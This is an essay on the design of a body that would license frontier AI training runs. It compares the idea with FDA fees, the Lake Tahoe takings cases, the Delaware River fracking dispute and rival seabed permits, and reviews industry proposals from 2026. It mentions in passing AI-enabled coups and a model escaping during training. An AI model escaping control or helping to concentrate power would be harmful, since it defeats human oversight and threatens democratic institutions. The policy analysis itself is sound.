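Few people outside the leading companies have trained a very large model, so the body would have to recruit from the firms it regulates. These experts might own shares in a former employer, hope to return to it, or share its assumptions. Secrecy makes the problem worse because fewer outsiders can check their work.

Strict rules against conflicts of interest would help, but they would also leave fewer reviewers for some cases. Suppose 20 of the body's 60 reviewers came from the largest developer. If all 20 must stay out of that company's cases, the body loses a third of its experts for what may be its most important applications. The body could require new staff to sell their shares, bar them from their former employer's cases for two years, and train its own specialists through universities. Current employees of developers could give evidence on the record,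 but should not draft decisions or vote.

Funding creates a similar dependence. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises to review most applications by set deadlines. The agency renegotiates these promises with the industry every five years. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. After the FDA disputed some of the data, the researchers corrected it but stood by their conclusion. This suggests that the danger comes more from the deadlines than from the fees themselves.

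Bank supervision offers a safer model. The ECB charges every bank it supervises an annual fee based on the bank's size and risk, regardless of how the ECB rules on that bank's applications. An AI body could charge developers in proportion to the compute they use and let the member legislatures set the total amount collected. Because there are so few developers, however, one company might pay half the budget, and its departure could leave the body unable to function. A reserve equal to a year's spending would reduce that risk.

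The body should also not earn money from the training runs it approves. Until 2010, a single US agency collected revenue from offshore oil drilling and regulated its safety. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people that year, the government split those tasks between separate offices.

### Control in the hands of a few governments

Even an honest and competent body would give its members unusual power. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), argues that licensing the development of powerful models would concentrate them among the few who have permission, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such concentration could threaten democracy. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials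 to cooperate, but capable enough AI systems could replace many of them.

A government can choose who leads the field by approving its allies' training runs and refusing their rivals'. It can do this even though, as supporters of an approval body can point out, a few companies already control the largest models and a power to refuse a run does not give a government a model of its own. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how much a government can do with one private letter.

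Several safeguards would make this kind of favouritism harder. The founding law could limit the grounds for refusal to safety and security, and forbid the body to consider a developer's politics or the opinions in its models' output. The body could publish every order within days, with any secret parts removed, so that outsiders could compare how it treats different companies. It should have no right to keep or use the models it inspects. Countries without a vote could at least receive its safety findings and send observers.

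Davidson and colleagues also recommend spreading access to powerful AI across several institutions, so that no small group controls it alone. For models that governments will use, a permit could require, for example, that legislators and courts have their own access.

Military training runs are the hardest case. Governments will want to exempt them, and EU law and the politics of congressional consent make an exemption likely. But a government that could train any model in secret, while the body it belongs to restricted everyone else, would gain the advantage that critics fear. Members could at least require the same tests for military runs, with cleared reviewers from outside the armed forces who report to a committee of the legislature.

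## Disputes between the body, its members and developers

A body that delays or refuses large training runs will face opponents with money and good lawyers. A developer can demand compensation, argue that the law does not cover its work, or look for another government willing to give it a permit. A member government can threaten to leave. Agencies that control land, rivers and the seabed have already faced all of these disputes.

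### Compensation for a pause

The Fifth Amendment forbids American governments to take private property for public use without paying. Courts extend this to some rules that prevent owners from using property they still own. If an approval body halted training while it wrote its first rules, developers might therefore seek compensation, as landowners at Lake Tahoe did.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The Tahoe agency's compact set deadlines for writing environmental standards and a new plan. Within months the agency concluded it could not meet them, so it stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land while it worked. Its first order ran from August 1981 to August 1983, and a stricter one ran until April 1984, for a total of 32 months. The plaintiffs were an association of about 2,000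 owners and some 400 people who had bought vacant lots, mostly to build a family home.

The Tahoe owners relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). Lucas had paid $975,000 for two coastal lots before a new law barred him from building on them. The Supreme Court held that a government must normally compensate an owner when it removes all economic use of their land. The Tahoe owners argued that they had lost all economic use of theirs for 32 months.

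The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that ownership extends over time as well as space, so a judge may not treat the months of a moratorium as a separate piece of property. Land recovers its value when a temporary ban ends. The Tahoe lots had kept some value even during the ban, when the US Forest Service bought more than 400 of them. The Court also feared that automatic compensation would make officials rush their plans or abandon moratoriums, and that owners would then hurry to build before the new rules took effect.

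Under the ruling, a government may still owe owners compensation for a pause. Courts must apply the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case, which weighs the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The Tahoe owners had failed this test in the trial court, partly because people there kept a lot for an average of 25 years before building, and the owners did not appeal on that point. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year may well deserve "special skepticism".

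Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented with two colleagues, counted the ban as lasting almost six years. A court had blocked the agency's new plan in 1984 for breaching the agency's own standards, so the owners still could not build until 1987. Rehnquist also saw little difference between temporary and permanent bans, since the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years. He argued that the government would have had to pay rent if it had leased the lots for six years, and that a ban on all use had much the same effect on the owners. He noted that California limits local building moratoria to two years and that some states allow only six months.

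Rehnquist is more convincing than the majority on fairness, because a few hundred owners bore the burden of keeping the lake clear for everyone. But the majority's argument about planning is stronger, and it would also apply to an approval body, which would need the same protection against a rush of training runs before its rules were ready.

A developer would probably have a weaker claim than the Tahoe owners in one respect, because it could still rent out its chips or use them to run existing models and so would rarely lose all economic use of them. American courts also protect goods less than land against this kind of rule. The majority cited an earlier decision that the government owed owners no compensation when it banned the sale of eagle feathers they already had.

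The Court's reasoning about time fits AI less well. The 32-month Tahoe moratorium lasted about a tenth of the 25 years that an average owner kept a lot. If an AI chip stays competitive for five years, a 32-month pause on training would take up more than half its useful life. Relative to the life of the chip, a training pause of about six months would be comparable to the Tahoe moratorium.

If the body demanded code or weights, it would also risk claims for compensation over trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. A body that kept and used a developer's weights would be more exposed to such claims than one that only delayed a run.

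Outside the United States, a foreign developer might bring a claim under an investment treaty. In 2022, arbitrators ordered Italy to pay the British oil company Rockhopper about 190 million euros after Italy banned drilling near its coast. Another panel annulled the award in 2025, but the case shows how expensive a ban can be. Members of an AI treaty could agree in advance that refusing a training run on safety grounds does not count as expropriation.

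The safest design is an interim ceiling rather than a total pause. Developers could repeat runs of a size that the body already understands, which would leave them a valuable use for their machines. If the body also wants to stop all larger runs, the founding law should end that stop after about six months. Developers could then apply for larger runs one by one, even if the full plan was late.

### When a refused applicant may sue

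Bernadine Suitum and her husband bought a lot near the Nevada shore of Lake Tahoe in 1972. Seventeen years later, by then a widow, she asked the Tahoe agency for permission to build a house. The agency found that the lot lay in a zone that carries runoff towards the lake, gave it a score of zero and refused. Its governing board rejected her appeal.

The agency did leave her some development rights that she could sell to owners of buildable lots. Its appraiser valued four of them at $1,500 to $2,500 each. When she sued for compensation, the agency argued that the suit was premature because nobody could know what she had lost until she tried to sell the rights.

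The justices disagreed in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Suitum v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1997). An owner must get a final decision on how she may use her land before suing, because planning boards often soften their general rules when somebody applies. But the agency had no discretion left over Suitum's lot, so she could sue without selling anything.

Under this rule, a developer would normally be too early to claim compensation if it had never applied for a permit, or if the body had invited it to resubmit with better security. A developer with a final refusal from the board could sue at once, even if the body had offered it something else in return. To avoid arguments about timing, the body should state in each refusal whether it is final and, if not, what the developer could change.

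An AI body could copy the idea of sellable rights if it capped the region's total training compute. A developer that could not use its share of the cap might sell it to another developer. The scheme would make no sense for a run that the body refused as too dangerous, because the buyer could carry out the same kind of run.

### What counts as a project

Disputes about an agency's mandate can last longer than disputes about money. The Delaware River compact requires the commission's approval for any "project" with a substantial effect on the basin's water. It defines a project as an activity or facility "for the conservation, utilization, control, development or management of water resources". The commission spent almost nine years in court over whether this definition covers a gas well.

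The dispute began in 2009, when the commission's executive director barred companies from most fracking in the upper basin unless the commission approved it. Fracking releases gas from shale by forcing water and chemicals into the rock. The commission then decided not to consider any wells until it had written rules for them, so companies could not get the approval they needed. It published draft rules in 2010 and received about 69,000 comments, but still had no final rules in 2016.

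That year Wayne Land and Mineral Group, which owned 75 acres in the Pennsylvania part of the basin, asked a federal court to declare that its planned well was not a project. The company argued that the well's purpose was to extract gas and that water was only a means. The commission replied that fracking uses water deliberately and repeatedly, and that many wells together could use an enormous amount. A single well may need five million gallons of water.

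The trial judge agreed with the commission, but the appeal judges did not. In *Wayne Land and Mineral Group LLC v. Delaware River Basin Commission* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found the definition of a project ambiguous, mainly because of the word "for". The judges reasoned that if every activity that used the basin's water were a project, the definition could cover a new skyscraper in New York City. They sent the case back for evidence of what the drafters had meant. They also criticised the commission for publishing no way to ask whether an application was necessary, even though a company that drilled without applying risked a fine of at least $90,000.

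The courts never settled whether the company's well was a "project". In February 2021, eight months before the trial was due, the commission used its separate power to control pollution to ban fracking in the basin that uses 300,000 gallons or more per well. In *Wayne Land and Mineral Group, LLC v. Delaware River Basin Commission* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania dismissed the case as moot, because the company could not drill even if its well was not a project.

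Two Pennsylvania state senators also sued over the 2009 moratorium, calling it an unconstitutional taking of property. Delaware Currents' *Judge dismisses Wayne Land and Mineral Group suit against DRBC over fracking* (2025) reports that a judge found they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. An appeals court agreed in 2022, according to WHYY's *Fracking ban in Delaware River Basin survives Pa. GOP lawmakers' challenge*. Butler Eagle's *Agency clarifies frack waste ban in Delaware River watershed* describes a lawsuit by an environmental group that accused the commission of quietly weakening a ban on dumping drilling wastewater. The group dropped the case once the commission had dealt with its main concerns.

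The dispute also divided Pennsylvania. Its governor's representative voted for the 2021 ban, as did those of the other three states, while the federal member abstained. Many Pennsylvania legislators opposed the ban. In a body that approves AI training, a governor could likewise cast a state's vote against the wishes of its legislature.

Critics of the Delaware commission's fracking ban point to the neighbouring Susquehanna basin, where a separate commission allows fracking. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a landowners' claim that ten years of drilling there had caused no "discernible impacts" on water quality. Pennsylvania, New York and the federal government belong to both commissions, so they have to defend opposite policies a few miles apart. They can reasonably reply that about 15 million people depend on the Delaware commission to protect their drinking water.

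After losing in court, opponents of the ban turned to Congress. Energy Security Freedom's *Drill Here, Drill Now!*, a post on a blog that campaigns against the ban, quotes a press release from Representative Scott Perry, whose bill would stop the river commissions from enforcing rules stricter than those of the state concerned. Perry blames "unelected bureaucrats", although four of the Delaware commission's five members are governors. Marcellus Drilling News' *DRBC Alarmed at Potential Loss of Authority to Ban Fracking* (2026), from a trade outlet that also opposes the ban, describes an amendment to a federal water bill that would have prevented both commissions from banning fracking. Republican leaders did not offer the amendment in July, and the ban was still in force in early September, according to the outlet's *Antis Rally to Defend DRBC Frack Ban* (2026).

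Perry's rule would ruin an AI compact because each host state could decide how strict the body was within its borders, and a state that wanted data centres could require very little.

The Delaware dispute suggests defining a training run by what the computation does, whatever its purpose. If the law covered computing "for the development of a frontier model", a company could say it was doing basic research or producing data. A company would find it much harder to dispute whether a computation changes a model's parameters and how many operations it uses. When a developer asks whether it needs a permit, the body should also answer within two weeks and be bound by its answer if the developer described its plans honestly.

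The founding law should also say whether the body can ban a whole class of training runs by ordinance. The Delaware commission avoided a trial over its permit power by using a different power, which let it do more than refuse a permit. An AI body with a vague general power to "prevent harm" could do the same. A ban on a class of runs should therefore need at least as many votes as any other ordinance, and should expire unless the board renews it.

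### Nevada's threat to leave

A member can weaken an agency just by preparing to leave it. In 2011, Nevada passed a law to withdraw from the Tahoe compact in October 2015 unless the plan and the voting rules changed. The governor could postpone the withdrawal for up to two years.

California responded with its own threat when two of its senators introduced a bill to revive the state's former planning agency on its side of the lake. If both states had carried out their threats, each would have regulated its own shore, as before 1969, even though pollution from either shore reaches the same water.

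Nevada's biggest complaint was the voting rules, which it failed to change in the 2013 settlement. It did get the updated plan, along with California's agreement that the agency should take account of changing economic conditions in its plans and that anyone challenging the regional plan in court should have to prove their case.

This was a fairly good outcome for the compact. Nevada had a real grievance about an old plan, and the long notice period gave both sides time to address it. But a threat to leave is a crude way to get an overdue review, and other members will copy it if it works. An AI compact could require a full review of its plan every two years and let any one member demand an earlier one. A state that disliked a particular refusal could still threaten to leave, but the other members would have less reason to consider its complaint fair.

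The same threat to withdraw would be stronger in an AI compact. Nevada and California would still have shared Lake Tahoe after a withdrawal, so they would have had to keep dealing with each other. A state that left an AI compact could immediately offer its data centres to developers the compact had refused.

### A second permit for the seabed

The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm that wants to collect metal-rich nodules from the Pacific floor, found a way to bypass the International Seabed Authority without any member having to leave. Its subsidiaries, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts with the Authority but need a further contract to mine commercially.

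In 2021 Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its rules for commercial mining. The authority missed the July 2023 deadline because its members still disagreed about environmental protection and how to share the profits.

The United States offered another route because it has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, on which the authority's power rests, and a 1980 US law lets the government issue its own permits for the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and within days The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary. In January 2026 the US ocean agency combined the exploration and mining stages into a single application procedure, which the company then used.

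The authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no country may authorise mining there on its own. The convention forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the system. The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which a treaty it never joined cannot remove. In July 2025 the authority's Council asked its expert commission to look into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The authority could act against the company's exploration contracts, but it cannot cancel an American permit.

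The authority's members have more practical influence over The Metals Company than the authority does. The company relies on a ship owned by the Swiss firm Allseas and has planned to process nodules in Japan. Both countries have joined the convention. If they forbade their companies to take part, The Metals Company would need another ship and another plant, which would take time and money.

A foreign permit is a more serious problem than ordinary leakage, in which a developer moves a training run to a country with no rules. The developer can expect the government that issued the permit to defend the run, perhaps with trade threats, rather than just leave it alone. The United States would be in a strong position to issue rival AI permits, so an international body without it would be fragile from the start.

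Founding governments could reduce this danger in advance by forbidding their chip makers, cloud companies and investors to support a run that the body had refused, even if someone else had permitted it. The body could also revoke the existing permits of a developer that used a rival permit. But it would have to do its work on time. The Metals Company's case for going elsewhere is stronger because the authority missed the deadline for finishing its rules.

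### What developers and their critics want

During 2026, leading AI companies accepted more outside control, though mostly in forms that would leave training decisions to them. OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

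Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. She objects that the requirement would be weakest when the evaluators were most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also warns against pre-empting state laws before the federal system works. The blueprint relies on ways to measure loss of control and AI-driven AI research that do not yet exist, so Congress could remove working state laws years before it had anything to replace them with.

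Anthropic went further eight days later. Khan describes its June framework as a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed. This would give the government approval power over finished models, but not over their training.

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. An evaluator who works inside a company will learn more than an official who reads its reports, but needs legal powers to stop a training run that the company wants to continue.

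Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the White House accord of 29 September encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training and hire outside auditors. The auditors report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Görgen also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027.

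| Position in 2026 | Who judges | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | Nothing |
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government | Deployment |
| Amodei's essay, September | Evaluators inside each company | Nothing, while the commitment is voluntary |
| White House accord, September | Auditors reporting to the company's board | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposals, November | The government | Training, if safeguards lag behind capabilities |

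Only Amodei's November proposals would give officials power over training itself. The companies' planned standards body could still help an approval body, which would need common tests and ways of reporting incidents. But whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous, as Khan says of CAISI. An approval body should therefore adopt the industry's tests only after its own experts have checked them, and should keep the power to change them.

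Opponents of licensing object to the idea itself. In 2023, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, set out ten principles for AI regulation. Two of them are that governments should regulate performance rather than process, and individual sectors rather than the technology. A permit for training conflicts with both, because it controls how a company makes a model before anyone knows what the model will do.

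Castro's approach works well for a model that recommends loans or reads X-rays, because a financial or medical regulator can check the results. It offers less protection against stolen weights or a model that escapes during training, because the harm may come before any regulated use begins. His principles are therefore a good argument for a high threshold, which would leave ordinary models to other regulators, but a weaker argument against requiring approval for the few largest runs.

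### Does approval entrench large companies?

Large companies can afford a permit more easily than small ones. How much this matters depends on the threshold. The table uses an invented figure of $10 million per application, covering staff time, testing and fees, and a computing cost of $2 per chip per hour at the speeds used earlier.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Cost of computing | Application as a share of that cost |
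|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | 720% |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 72% |
| 10^26 | $139 million | 7% |
| 5 × 10^26 | $694 million | 1.4% |

Any developer that can afford a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP can afford to apply for approval, but for a run of 10^25 FLOP the application might stop a university or a new company. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint promises to protect start-ups, but its audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for any company trying to reach the frontier, and nobody has decided where the threshold lies or who pays. A fee proportional to compute would help, but a small developer may still spend almost as much as a large one on staff time and testing.

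Studies of other industries partly support the objection. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained the most. The law did not require permits, so a permit system could have a larger effect.

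Ariel Dora Stern's 2017 study of medical devices offers a closer comparison to prior approval. The first company to seek US approval for a new kind of device waited about a third longer than the next one, and small firms were less likely to go first. In AI, however, the largest companies usually go first, so they would face the longest reviews, and later applicants could rely on tests and standards the body had already developed.

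People can easily overestimate how much regulation keeps new companies out of a market. Almost no new banks opened in the US after the 2008 financial crisis, when supervision became stricter. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of the fall in new banks would have happened anyway, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. High computing costs could similarly keep new companies from developing frontier AI even if nobody needed a permit.

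The objection is therefore strong if the threshold is low and fairly weak if it is high. A greater danger at the top of the industry is that leading companies will shape the safety standards around their own methods. They might also exaggerate the risks of rivals' applications. The body could let competitors submit evidence without giving them a right to a hearing. It could also lend small applicants testers and secure computers.

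### Do regional rules drive development away?

Research on environmental rules suggests that they do lead some businesses to relocate, but that the effect is often exaggerated. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules had small effects on trade and factory location compared with factors such as transport costs and access to customers. The effects were larger for industries that use a lot of energy, as AI training does.

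The effects can also be larger within a country. Michael Greenstone compared US counties under stricter federal air pollution rules with other counties. Between 1972 and 1987, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to other counties, so the national loss was smaller. A compact of a few US states would be in a similar position to the stricter counties, because a developer could move to a state outside it and keep the same currency, customers and federal law.

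The closest example from computing is Singapore, which paused approvals for new data centres in 2019 because they used so much electricity, and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. Across the strait, the Malaysian state of Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 companies had built or planned more than 1,000 megawatts there. The pause cannot explain all of this growth, because cheap land and power also attracted companies and much of the growth came after the pause ended. But Johor shows how quickly computing can grow just outside a restricted area.

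A permit that takes weeks gives developers much less reason to move than a pause of several years. Suppose the 145-day run costs about $700 million in computing, and renting chips outside the compact costs 20 percent more, so moving would add $140 million. At the earlier estimate of $2 million per day of delay, a 60-day review would cost the developer $120 million, slightly less than moving. A 90-day review would cost $180 million, making it cheaper to leave.

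This calculation covers only delay. A developer that expects a refusal would lose the whole value of the run by staying, so it would leave even if the review took a single day. Faster reviews can keep developers that expect approval, while those planning the most dangerous runs have the strongest reason to leave.
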